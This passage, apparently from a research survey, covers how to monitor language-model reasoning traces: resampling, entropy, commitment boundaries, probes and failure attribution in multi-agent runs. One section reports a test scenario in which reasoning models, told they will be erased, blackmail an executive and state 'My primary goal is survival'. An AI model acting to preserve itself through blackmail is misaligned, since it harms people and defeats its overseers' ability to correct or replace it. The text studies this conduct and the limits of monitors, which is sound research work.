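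A conclusion may also add little for a reader who has the rest of the trace. In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026), researchers gave traces to a second model and measured how accurately it answered the question. Deleting every sentence that declared the answer made little or no difference to accuracy. Accuracy fell almost linearly as the researchers cut more from the end, which suggests the useful information was spread through the trace.

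### Forking tokens

Researchers can also resample from single tokens. Bigelow and colleagues introduced the idea of a forking token, whose replacement would redirect the text, and looked for such tokens in answers from GPT-3.5. At each position, they considered up to ten of the most likely tokens and sampled 30 continuations from each one with a probability of at least 5%. They used a second model to extract the final answers, then a statistical test to look for abrupt changes in the distribution of answers along the text.

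The tests covered seven tasks, with 30 examples each. The share of examples with at least one abrupt change ranged from 0% for a simple coin-flip puzzle to 63% for a task that joins the last letters of four names. It was 27% for school mathematics and 43% for multiple-choice knowledge questions.

In one case, the model had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely until the model wrote "Mia" at token 34. After that, almost all continuations ended in Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967. The token that changed the answer was also the false claim, so a fact-checker that read it would find the error. In a mathematics problem, however, an opening bracket helped determine which of two wrong answers was more likely, and a bracket contains no claim to check.

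A much cheaper way to look for forks is entropy, which a monitor can compute from the probabilities the model produces anyway:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over all possible next tokens, and p is the probability of each. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) computed H for more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition mathematics problems. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth were above 0.672, which is close to the entropy of an even choice between two tokens (0.693 in natural logarithms). The most uncertain tokens were often words that connect or redirect an argument, such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose". The least uncertain ones mostly completed words, code or formulas.

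Two experiments suggest that the uncertain tokens matter as a group. In the first, making the model's choices less random at those tokens hurt its results much more than doing so at other tokens. The second used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on only the most uncertain fifth of its tokens scored 7.7 and 11 points higher on competition problems from two different years than one trained on all of them. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the two methods did about equally well.

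### Uncertain tokens that change nothing

A monitor has to choose individual tokens, and entropy is a poor guide to which ones matter. For example, a model may be unsure whether to write "company" or "company's" even though the choice doesn't affect the answer. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (Pang, Cao and Luo, 2025) therefore uses entropy only to pick candidates. It takes the five most uncertain positions in a response, tries three alternative tokens at each, and generates ten continuations from each alternative. A position counts as a fork if more than half the continuations from at least one alternative reach a different answer. This method requires 150 continuations per response and misses any fork outside the five positions.

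The task was to decide whether two numbers in company documents referred to the same fact. A model that had first learned from human explanations often forked at words that bear directly on the decision, such as "different", "not" and "annual". Models trained in other ways forked more often at general words such as "but", "if" and "because". A fixed list of suspicious words would therefore not work equally well for all models.

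Other studies confirm that a model's uncertainty about a token, measured as entropy, often doesn't match the token's influence. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that most planning tokens were among the 30% with the highest entropy, but that fewer than a tenth of high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. *Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?* (2026) knocked out tokens and measured the effect on the model's performance to identify which ones it needs for reasoning. On a set of mathematics problems, this effect had almost no correlation with entropy (between -0.07 and 0.07).

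*Self-Reflective Generation at Test Time* (2025) presents a more favourable view. Its entropy monitor runs while the model writes and mostly flags words such as "the", "so", "but" and "maybe". The paper argues that the model chooses its next step at these words, because they often occur at clause boundaries. Their location is consistent with that explanation, but the monitor could also be flagging a harmless choice between "so" and "thus". *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) gives some reason for doubt. When the researchers gave a model extra information about the answer, the tokens whose probability changed most were largely interchangeable words such as "But", "So" and "Wait". Many of the same words appeared among both the largest increases and the largest decreases, so the direction of the change did not identify the useful ones.

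Even at a real fork, a judge may need the rest of the solution and the original problem to notice an error. In a problem from *The Direction of Ignorance* about copying a manuscript, the fork is the full stop after "$20 to copy", after which the model leaves out the ten copies.

### Sentences that have a substitute

Resampling can also miss a sentence that matters. Suppose one sentence in the chatbot's trace takes the 4 mg dose from the label and a later one confirms it from the patient leaflet. If either sentence is enough to produce the right answer, removing only one changes nothing, so both get an importance near zero, even though removing both might change every answer. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not fully deal with this problem, called overdetermination.

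A milder form occurs when the model restores an idea the researchers removed. The comparison in *Thought Anchors* excludes continuations that restore the idea immediately, but it may still return ten sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore keep resampling until the idea no longer returns. They define the sentence's resilience as the number of rounds this takes, and they compute importance only from continuations in which the idea never returns.

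In the test scenario, an AI assistant reads in company emails that an executive plans to erase it and is having an affair. Four reasoning models each produced 20 traces that led to blackmail. All types of sentence seemed about equally important by the ordinary measure, but sentences that formed a plan stood out by the stricter one. Statements such as "My primary goal is survival" disappeared after one to four rounds and had an importance of only about 0.001 to 0.003.

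This is evidence that such statements don't drive the blackmail, though Macar and colleagues caution that the text may not reflect what happens inside the model. A monitor could still treat the statements as a warning, since they can signal blackmail without causing it.

The stricter measure doesn't solve the problem of the label and the leaflet if the model treats them as different ideas. It also leaves fewer continuations to count. Even with the simpler filter, Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates become unreliable when fewer than about ten continuations differ from the original sentence.

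Like IUQ, resampling can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time, because no sentence then changes the answer. Bogdan and colleagues avoided this by choosing problems that the model solved only some of the time, and Macar and colleagues chose job applications that received mixed decisions. An operator can't select users' questions this way.

### The cost of resampling and cheaper substitutes

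Analysing one answer with a 144-sentence trace takes 14,400 continuations at 100 per sentence, or about 30 million tokens if each continuation is about half as long as the trace. The token-by-token method of Bigelow and colleagues used about a million tokens per response, on shorter texts. Macar and colleagues think resampling is better suited to later analysis than to live monitoring, although they expect that choosing positions carefully could greatly reduce the computation.

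Editing the trace by hand is quicker but can mislead. In the blackmail scenario, inserting handwritten doubts or sentences from other traces had little effect on how often the models blackmailed. Similar sentences that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects. A monitor that relied on such edits could wrongly report that the reasoning had no influence.

AttriCoT, a method from *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026), estimates how sentences in a reasoning trace influence each other without generating new text. It deletes one sentence at a time and measures how much the deletion lowers the probability the model assigns to each later sentence of the original trace. A linear formula then estimates the influence of every sentence on every later one. For a trace of 144 sentences and a short question, this takes about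 150 passes through the model. On school mathematics, AttriCoT predicted the effects of deletions better than the attention-blocking method from *Thought Anchors*, with maximum gains of 15% to 30% depending on the model.

AttriCoT explains only the trace the model wrote, not others it might have written. If deleting a plan makes the next calculation less likely, the plan gets a high score, even if the model would have reached the same answer another way. One version also deletes random pairs of sentences, which could expose substitutes such as the label and the leaflet. But 150 sentences form 11,175 pairs, so testing 150 random pairs gives about a 1.3% chance of including the right one.

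Once an operator has identified receiver heads, using them takes just one pass. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) used them to compare how two models read the same traces. Even before one model had trained on the other's traces, their rankings of sentences correlated at 0.70 on mathematics and 0.67 on general knowledge. Their top-five lists shared roughly two or three sentences. This gives some hope that a small open model could find influential sentences in another model's trace.

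But position may explain part of the agreement. Each token has a fixed amount of attention, so a late sentence has to share it with more earlier sentences. In an example from Bogdan and colleagues, two prominent sentences early in a trace might each get half the attention, while ten later on might each get a tenth. Tokens also tend to attend to recent text, which favours late sentences because all the text after them is close. Bogdan and colleagues ignore attention between sentences fewer than four apart and report no sign that position invalidates their findings, but they don't fully correct for position. An operator should check whether receiver heads do better than a ranking based on position alone.

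### Reading the plan or the conclusion

A monitor that reads influential sentences can find the source of a problem before its consequences appear. In the blackmail traces, the plan comes before the email, so there is still time to stop the model. In the velmorane trace, a monitor can tell from the conclusion of "40 mg" that the dose is wrong, but it needs the sentence "The box says 40, so 40 mg" to see where the dose came from.

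The conclusion is still what the patient acts on, and it is easier to check than a sentence like "Let me convert the number to decimal," which is neither true nor false and doesn't show a judge whether the arithmetic that follows is right. An error in that arithmetic may have low average importance because the model usually corrects it, but it may go uncorrected in a particular trace. A monitor that skipped the conclusion would miss such an error.

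Sometimes no single sentence in a trace has a large influence on its outcome. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and selected traces that followed the hint without mentioning it. They added progressively longer openings of each trace to a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The share of wrong answers usually rose gradually, with no jump at any one sentence. The hint also affected what the model left out, as the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had received a hint. A judge reading only the five most important sentences could easily find nothing wrong with any of them.

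A live monitor may be able to use a sentence's type in place of its measured influence. Bogdan and colleagues trained a linear probe to recognise the eight types from hidden states, and it reached an average F1 of 0.71. Planning and doubt made up about 30% of the sentences, so a judge limited to those types would read about 43 of the 144 sentences, plus the final answer. Neither *Thought Anchors* nor *Thought Branches* tested whether this would catch more errors than reading the final answer alone.

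A monitor outside the company might not get the sentences that change a trace's outcome. Hartman and colleagues propose deleting them from published traces to stop competitors from training models on those traces. Their method deletes planning, doubt and self-checking first and leaves the final answer intact, so an outside monitor would lose much of the evidence of how the model chose its approach.

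## When a reasoning trace has settled on its answer

Stopping the model after each sentence and making it answer immediately takes far less compute than resampling. This method misses planning sentences, but it can show when the answer stops changing. A monitor with this information could raise the alarm before the model finishes, and might not have to read the rest.

### Forcing an answer after every sentence

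Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut a trace after each sentence. They add the marker that ends the model's reasoning and the start of a conclusion ("Therefore, the final answer is"), and the model fills in its likeliest answer. The confidence pᵢ after sentence i is the probability of that answer's first token. The commitment boundary i* is the sentence that brings the largest rise:

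i* = the sentence i with the largest pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

The table applies this to a slightly longer version of the chatbot's trace about velmorane, with invented numbers.

| Trace cut after | Forced answer | Confidence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | 10 mg | 0.20 | |
| "The box says 40, so 40 mg." | 40 mg | 0.60 | +0.40 |
| "Wait, that is the number of tablets." | 4 mg | 0.45 | −0.15 |
| "The dose is 4 mg." | 4 mg | 0.95 | +0.50 |
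| "Let me check the label again." | 4 mg | 0.94 | −0.01 |
| "Yes, 4 mg once a day." | 4 mg | 0.96 | +0.02 |

The boundary is the sentence "The dose is 4 mg." Scalena and colleagues count a forced answer as a guess only if its confidence is more than halfway from the first value to the last, which here means above 0.58. The 40 mg after the first sentence is therefore a temporary guess, but the 4 mg after "Wait" does not count yet. They compare each forced answer with the model's final answer rather than the correct one, so by this definition a trace can settle on a wrong dose.

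Using only the first token makes some numbers indistinguishable. If a model writes numbers digit by digit, "4" and "40" begin with the same token and get the same confidence score. Scalena and colleagues discard traces with such clashes, which were about 9% of traces overall but 57% of those that Google's gemma-4-26B wrote for one set of competition problems. A monitor that checks doses would often have this problem.

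The formula could also place the boundary at a sudden jump to a wrong guess. The main text defines confidence in terms of whichever answer is most likely at that moment, so such a jump could produce the largest rise.

### Where the boundary falls

Scalena and colleagues applied the method to three open models, using two sets of mathematics problems, a set of logic puzzles, and the graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise in a trace was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so one sentence usually accounted for most of the change. The boundary came 43% to 68% of the way through this model's traces, depending on the test set, and only 13% to 23% of the way through gemma-4-26B's.

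Agents seem to settle on an action at a similar point. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a median of 50.6% of the trace came after the agent had committed to an action. Before committing, the agent changed its preferred action six times on average. Agents committed about a third of the way through the shortest traces and 60% of the way through the longest.

A reader can't locate the boundary from the wording of a trace. Scalena and colleagues found that sentences opening with words such as "wait", "but" and "check" are about as common after the boundary as before it. A judge that takes "Wait, let me check" as a sign of an open question will often be wrong.

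A live monitor cannot compute the boundary directly, because it can identify the largest rise only when the trace is complete. Scalena and colleagues therefore trained an attention probe to detect the boundary from hidden states. At the end of each sentence, the probe uses the states from recent sentences to classify the model as having no guess, a temporary guess or its final answer. It signals a boundary after two consecutive "final" classifications. The researchers trained the probe on one of the mathematics sets, and the table shows its results on other problems from that set.

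| Model | Signalled too early | Never signalled | Median delay, as a share of the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 6% | 0% | 9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2% | 0% | 19% |
| gemma-4-26B | 16% | 25% | 30% |

The probe rarely fired too early for the first two models, although the rate of early signals rose as high as 21% on the other test sets. Scalena and colleagues report that it detected 98% of Qwen3-14B's boundaries but picked the exact boundary sentence in only 4% of traces. The detection rate and the early-signal rate add up to 100%, so a "detection" apparently includes any signal after the boundary, however late.

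Stopping gpt-oss-20b at the first "final" verdict saved 39% of the reasoning tokens and kept 89% of the accuracy of the full traces. Waiting for five such verdicts in a row saved 26% and kept 98%. Some of the first verdicts must therefore have come before the model had done all the reasoning it needed.

### Whether the text after the boundary matters

Scalena and colleagues describe the text after the boundary, or tail, as epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the answer but has little or no effect on it. To test this, they took gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition mathematics and changed a random share of the numbers by up to 5. In one condition they kept only the text up to the boundary and changed numbers there. In the other they kept the whole trace and changed numbers only in the tail. In both conditions they then forced the model to answer.

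| Numbers altered | Same answer, prefix altered | Same answer, tail altered |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The prefix clearly matters more in this test, but the tail still matters. Altering half the numbers in the tail changed the answer in 28% of runs, even though the text up to the boundary was intact. Deleting the tail changes nothing because the model's own tail usually agrees with the answer it has already reached, but a tail that disagrees can still change the answer.

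The comparison also exaggerates the difference between the two parts. When the researchers altered the prefix, they also deleted the tail, which might have corrected the errors. When they altered the tail, they left a correct derivation above it in the model's context. A fairer test would keep the full trace in both conditions.

Altering numbers can also damage the stated answer rather than the reasoning. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave Qwen 2.5-3B worked solutions to school mathematics problems that ended with a line such as "The answer is 24". Corrupting the last third of the solution lowered accuracy by 76 percentage points. When Garcia removed the answer line first, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points. In another test, accuracy was 40% when correct reasoning ended with a wrong answer line and 95% when corrupted reasoning ended with the right one. Models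 with 7 billion parameters almost always followed the wrong answer line, but a 32-billion-parameter model did so in only 1% of cases.

This could affect both conditions of the boundary test. The altered prefix ends with the boundary sentence, which may state the answer, and the model has to answer immediately after it. If the alteration changes that answer, the model may copy the wrong number. A long tail may repeat the answer several times, so changing a fifth of its numbers leaves most of the copies intact.

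The result is further limited because Scalena and colleagues kept only traces where reasoning helped. They dropped questions that the model answered correctly without reasoning, and traces in which reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5, so every remaining trace had to contain a substantial rise somewhere. By this description, the sample would also include hardly any of the traces that matter most for monitoring, which are those that ended with a wrong answer, such as when the model found the right dose and then abandoned it.

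### When a settled answer changes

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes whether the correct answer is available from whether it is stable. The answer is available at a given point in the trace if the model gives it when stopped there and forced to answer, and stable if the model also gives it at every later stopping point. Both properties describe a single finished trace, so they don't show whether the model could have continued differently from the same point.

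In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) tested whether a reasoning model keeps a correct answer when it continues reasoning. They found 379 traces in which a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave the correct answer when stopped partway, and sampled four new continuations from the first such point in each. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average. In 348 of the 379 traces, all four continuations kept the correct answer.

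Most of the losses came from a few problems. Twelve of the original traces had ended in a wrong answer, and only 48% of the new continuations from those twelve stopping points ended correctly, compared with 98% from the others. The forced answer was correct at the stopping point in both groups, so it could not have distinguished the answers that were likely to change. Each stopping point was the first at which the forced answer was correct, and it may come before the commitment boundary, where the answer could be less likely to change.

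Zhou and colleagues also inserted a false correction ("Wait, I made an error earlier", followed by a wrong answer) at 90 of the points. When they stopped the model right afterwards and forced an answer, it was correct in only 32% of cases. When they let the model continue, its final answer was correct in 94%, almost the same as without the insertion. The forced answer mostly repeated the wrong number the model had just read, which the model corrected when it continued reasoning. A monitor that relied on the forced answer would have flagged about two-thirds of these traces, nearly always by mistake.

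A forecast of the final result has the opposite weakness, because it leaves out how likely the current answer is to be right. Suppose two traces each have a 50% chance of ending correctly, but the current answer has a 75% chance of being right in one and 25% in the other. Stopping now raises the chance of a correct answer in the first trace and lowers it in the second, although the forecast is the same for both. Zhou and colleagues conclude that deciding whether to stop requires both probabilities, measured at the same point.

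### Answers that are readable before the reasoning

Some final answers can be predicted almost from the start of a reasoning trace. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways to predict a model's final choice on multiple-choice questions from part of its trace: using an attention probe, forcing the model to answer early, and having a language model read the text, with the option to reply that no answer was clear yet. They used DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, both far larger than the models in most probing studies.

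On MMLU-Redux, a broad test that mostly requires recall, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the beginning, while the text monitor caught up later. The researchers call reasoning performative when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as though it were still working it out. They measure this by the difference in how the probe's accuracy and the text monitor's accuracy rise along the trace. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on the much harder GPQA-Diamond, where both improved together. GPT-OSS showed a smaller contrast between the tests, with 0.435 on MMLU-Redux and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

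In one trace, about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe assigned a probability of more than 90% to the eventual answer before the reasoning began. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. But high confidence did not always last. On a question about Python, the probe's confidence in one option reached 90%, and then the model wrote that the question concerned a newer version of the language. Both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another option.

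Words of doubt were still somewhat informative. Steps in which the model reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realisation were about twice as common in ordinary traces as in traces where the probe stayed above 90% throughout. But Boppana and colleagues found no consistent link between where these steps occurred and where the probe's reading shifted, so a monitor cannot use the word "wait" to locate a change of answer.

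*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model decides to call a tool, a choice that matters for agents. A linear probe on the hidden state just before the first reasoning token predicted the choice with an AUROC above 0.90 for two models on two test sets. The AUROC dipped about 5% of the way into the trace and then recovered. The early prediction matched one from the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

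To test whether this early signal affects behaviour, the researchers used steering: they added a fixed vector, the average difference between cases with and without a tool call, to the hidden states while the model ran. At the highest strength, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the test set and the direction. A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none. When a user asked one model to play a song and the only tool set the volume, the model normally explained that it could not play music, but under steering it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

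The experiment shows that the direction of this vector influences the choice, but not that the choice was final before the reasoning started, because the researchers kept adding the vector while the model reasoned. The probe may also detect features of the request that make one choice likely, such as a list of tools that contains nothing suitable. Even when a model is very likely to call a tool, it can still choose not to if its reasoning reveals a missing detail.

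An early forecast of success is even weaker evidence. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, used Qwen3-8B's first four reasoning tokens to predict whether it would solve a mathematics problem, with an AUROC of 0.84. The AUROC was 0.77 among easy problems and 0.72 among hard ones, so part of the overall score came from telling easy problems from hard ones. The model was also limited to 512 tokens, so some failures were probably unfinished solutions. Such a probe can warn that an answer may be wrong, but it does not identify the answer.

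### Answers that take most of the trace

Garcia found that models settled on their answers much later in school mathematics. Two Qwen 2.5 models wrote step-by-step solutions, and Garcia stopped them after each step and asked for the result. After the first step, the 3-billion-parameter model could correctly answer only 3.5% of the problems it eventually solved, and the 7-billion-parameter model only 4.1%. Across all problems, the smaller model's accuracy was 2% after one step, 14% after two and 27% after three, compared with 56% for complete solutions.

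Differences between the tasks explain much of the disagreement. A model may recall a historical term, or recognise that no tool fits a request, as soon as it has read the question. But it usually can't add up a shopping bill without the intermediate sums, and it has no list of options to guess from. The models also differ. Garcia's are small and write short solutions, while DeepSeek-R1 is very large and has learned to write long traces.

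Scalena and colleagues conclude that the position of the boundary depends more on the model family than on difficulty, whereas Boppana and colleagues emphasise difficulty. Part of this difference may come from how they selected traces. Scalena and colleagues removed the questions that a model could answer correctly without reasoning. These are probably the questions on which Boppana and colleagues found the earliest answers.

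An operator therefore can't apply a figure such as 50% from one study to a different chatbot. The answer to a question about a common drug may be readable at once, while a dose that depends on a patient's weight and kidney function may not be readable until the calculation is nearly complete.

### A probe may be reading the next word

When a model weighs several answers in its reasoning trace, it has to name them. Just before it writes "40", its hidden state must contain the information needed to produce "40", and a probe for the final answer could pick up this signal even if the model is about to reject 40 mg. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, call this an imminent-emission signal and propose a control for it. At each position, they train two probes of the same design, one to predict the next candidate the model will name and one to predict its final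 answer.

Their main test uses artificial puzzles with several candidate answers, and the models write out their reasoning as ordinary text. The researchers read the hidden state at the token just before the model first names a wrong candidate, provided it has not yet named the right one. They use only solutions that end correctly, so the next candidate and the final answer always differ.

| Model | Next candidate (chance level) | Final answer (chance level) |
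|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.966 (0.234) | 0.221 (0.186) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.867 (0.244) | 0.240 (0.192) |

In Qwen, the probes identified the coming word almost perfectly but did little better than chance on the final answer. In Qwen's conclusions, the probe for the final answer was right 18% of the time sixteen tokens before the model wrote the answer, 86% one token before, and 39% two tokens after. A high reading just before the answer could easily be mistaken for a decision.

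When Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for the final answer to Qwen's hidden states, the probe's accuracy rose from 22% to 32% even at a tenth of the signal's full strength, so the probe was not simply too weak to find an answer. But the model might still represent its answer in a form that this probe cannot read.

An exploratory experiment replaced the hidden state before one candidate's name with the state from before another's. The model then named the other candidate in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% without replacement. The experiment had no preset limit for what would count as no effect, so this result is only suggestive. It fits the idea that the signal controls the next name and has little to do with the conclusion.

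The result reversed in a thinking model. Han and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions from MMLU with its reasoning mode on. Like Boppana and colleagues, they used an attention probe that reads the whole trace so far. They tested positions where the next option the model mentioned was not its final answer. Compared with always naming the most common letter, the probe for the next option gained 23 percentage points and the probe for the final answer gained 63.

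The probe for the final answer still gained 40 points at positions before the model had mentioned any option, so this second signal reflected more than what the model had already written. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's wrong answer 80% of the time and the correct one only 12% of the time, so it had not merely learned to solve the questions.

Han and colleagues can't say what reversed the result, because the model, the task, the positions and the type of probe all changed together. An exploratory run of Qwen3.5-4B on MMLU also favoured the final answer, which suggests that the model is not the whole explanation. They tried to run the puzzles under the new conditions, but the probes for the next candidate did not train reliably. The type of probe may well matter, since Boppana and colleagues found that linear probes on single tokens performed near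 chance, while attention probes on the same traces worked.

### What a monitor may infer from a readable answer

If a probe reads "40 mg" a third of the way through a trace, that reading alone does not show which of three cases holds. The model may be about to write "40" and reject it, it may be ready to answer 40 mg if stopped now, or it may be on course to give the patient 40 mg.

A monitor can check the first possibility with little extra compute by running a second probe for the next number the model will mention. If both probes give "40", the monitor should wait until the model has written the number, then check whether the final-answer probe still gives "40" over the following sentences. A forced answer needs the same delay because the latest number can strongly affect it, as the false corrections in the study by Zhou and colleagues show.

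A reading that persists is good evidence of what the model would answer if stopped. To forecast the final answer, the operator also needs to know how often similar readings have later changed on the same model and the same kind of question. With the small DeepSeek model, a monitor that stopped reading at the first correct forced answer would have passed an answer that later turned wrong in about 36 of every 1,000 cases. That may be acceptable for saving computation on trivia questions, but not for checking doses.

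The evidence therefore justifies an early warning more readily than an early pass. If "40 mg" stays readable, the monitor can send the trace to a larger model, or hold back a tool call that would order the drug, while the chatbot continues. If "4 mg" stays readable, the monitor should still check the finished answer, because this takes little extra work and the finished answer contains claims that the forced answer leaves out, such as the warning about blood thinners.

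When the model has given a wrong dose, the best place to look for the misread box is in the sentences up to the commitment boundary. A run of checks after the boundary is weak evidence that the model reconsidered. This approach works only when the task has one answer to settle on. Scalena and colleagues did not test agents that use tools over many steps, and they caution that such runs may have no commitment boundary.

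## Finding the decisive step in an agent's trajectory

When an agent fails at a task, an investigator can try to trace the failure to one step, even if the run has no commitment boundary. Researchers call this failure attribution.

### The earliest correction that saves the run

Number the steps of a failed run τ from 1 to T, and let Z be 1 for a run that succeeds and 0 for one that fails. Replace the action at step t with a correct one, keep all the earlier steps, and let the run continue from there. Call the new run τ⁽ᵗ⁾. The decisive error step is the smallest t that turns failure into success:

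t* = min { t : Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 1 }

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that has to count the films two rankings share. At step 12, a browsing agent retrieves a table that correctly places *Demon Slayer* tenth in the domestic ranking and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it. At step 16, another agent compares the rankings but puts *Wonder Woman 1984* in the domestic top ten and leaves out *Demon Slayer*. It therefore finds five shared films instead of six, and the team reports five at step 19.

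Step 12 contains no mistake. The definition takes the smallest t because the run can be saved either by correcting step 16 or by changing "five" to "six" at step 19. A monitor that reads only the end can at best notice that the count is wrong. The misreading that produced the wrong count is at step 16, and the evidence against that misreading is at step 12.

The definition doesn't specify what happens after the correction. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, also correct the later actions. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, let the agents continue on their own, so they can make further mistakes. Suppose the pharmacy agent follows a broken link at step 2, goes straight back, and then opens the page about the wrong drug at step 4. If all later actions are corrected, fixing step 2 is enough to save the run, so a harmless slip counts as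 the decisive error. If the agent continues on its own, it will probably still open the wrong page, so the decisive error is at step 4. The second reading is more useful to a monitor, and annotators seem to follow it in practice, because they look for the mistake that led to the failure.

### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang, Yin and colleagues also built Who&When, the benchmark that most later studies use. It contains 184 failed runs on questions from GAIA and AssistantBench, two collections of realistic tasks for assistants. In 126 of the runs, which have at most ten steps, an algorithm assembled a team of GPT-4o agents for the question. The other 58 runs, some with 130 steps, come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents. The researchers discarded all successful runs.

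Three experts divided the logs among themselves. For each run, they named one responsible agent and one decisive step, gave a reason, and marked whether they were sure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. They discussed the uncertain labels until everyone agreed, then checked one another's work. The labelling took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per run.

GPT-4o then searched for the errors in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found an error, or repeatedly chose the half of the log it judged to contain the error. The table shows how often each method was correct when GPT-4o was not given the right answer to the task.

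| Method | Agent, algorithm-built teams | Agent, hand-built team | Step, algorithm-built teams | Step, hand-built team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Whole log | 51.1% | 53.4% | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 26.0% | 32.8% | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Repeated halving | 30.1% | 36.2% | 16.6% | 6.9% |

On the short runs, random guessing found the right step more often than any of the three methods. On runs of more than 90 steps, the three methods almost never found the exact step. Reading the whole log worked best for naming the agent (53.5%), and reading step by step worked best for naming the step (14.2%). These often-quoted figures average over both kinds of team and include tests in which GPT-4o was given the right answer.

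### Newer judges on the same runs

Newer models do better, but by how much depends on the study. In *TrajDebug*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro each full log with a single prompt. It found the exact step in 42.1% of the runs by algorithm-built teams and 19.0% of those by the hand-built team, or 35% overall. When Deng and colleagues had the same model read the whole log at once, it found the exact step in 14.7% of runs.

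The prompts probably explain much of this gap. In the test by Deng and colleagues, the model missed the decisive step by exactly one in 58 of the 184 runs, about twice as often as it was right. Such a miss hardly matters to an engineer who will read the passage anyway, but it matters a lot when comparing methods, because a new method can appear to double the accuracy of a judge that needed only a better prompt.

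### Following an error through the run

DeFA, the method of Deng and colleagues, uses a language model to draw links between steps. Some links follow from the format of the log, such as one from a tool request to its result, and others from the content, such as one from a retrieved number to the calculation that uses it. The model then lists suspicious steps and traces where each got its information and what later steps did with its output. In the film example, this gives the chain 12 → 16 → 19. In a final prompt, the model is asked to compare the candidates and judge whether a correct action was possible at each one and would have saved the run. For long logs, the model reads one segment in full and summaries of the others.

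With GLM-5.2, DeFA found the exact step in 52.7% of the Who&When runs, and the labelled step was among its candidates in 83%. Accuracy fell to 40.2% when the model got the same candidates without the links that show how errors spread, so the links help it choose among the candidates as well as find them. But on runs of 33 to 130 steps, DeFA found the exact step only 17.2% of the time.

Choosing the decisive step is hard because failed runs contain many mistakes that aren't decisive. Qi and colleagues had annotators mark every error in 50 failed runs. They counted 381, of which 50 were decisive. The agents later repaired 205 of the other 331. Another 104 persisted to the end, and 22 were never corrected but had no effect. In one of those 22 cases, an agent counted four search results as two, but nothing later depended on the count.

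TrajDebug therefore tracks what happened after each error. It lists an error only if it can quote both the mistaken statement and the instruction, result or earlier statement that it contradicts. It then groups errors that contradict the same thing, and keeps only those that caused an irreversible change, are still visible in later steps or the final state, or took more than half the run to repair. A model picks the decisive step from the remaining errors.

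Averaged over seven test sets, this elaborate procedure raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 25.7% with a single prompt to 34.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, reached 31.3% with a single prompt, so the procedure improved accuracy slightly more than switching models would have.

### Training on labelled failures

A small model can also learn to find the decisive step from examples. In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) generated more than 2,000 examples automatically. For a failed run, DeepSeek-R1 proposes a correction at each step in turn, the agents replay the rest, and the first step whose correction makes the run succeed becomes the label. For a successful run, the program corrupts one action, and if the run then fails, that action is the label. The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on these examples by reinforcement learning, giving half the reward for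 naming the right agent and half for naming a step close to the right one.

When it wasn't given the correct answer to the task, AgenTracer's model found 37.3% of the decisive steps in the algorithm-generated part of Who&When and 20.7% in the handcrafted part. Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model without AgenTracer's training, found 38.8% and 19.0%.

Jin and colleagues work with hidden states instead of text. They found that the hidden states of decisive steps looked much like those of other steps in the same runs. Their method, ReCast, trains an additional network on 1,496 labelled failures and 1,044 successful runs to separate the two. It found 45.4% of the decisive steps on the algorithm-built part and 33.3% on the hand-built part.

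### Comparing a run with other runs

Labelling individual steps is expensive, but an operator often knows which runs failed. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses failed runs without labels for where each one went wrong. Most steps in a failed run are still ordinary, so the main patterns in the hidden states describe ordinary behaviour. The paper's method, SOAP, selects a band of these patterns and gives a step a high error score S when its hidden state follows them only weakly.

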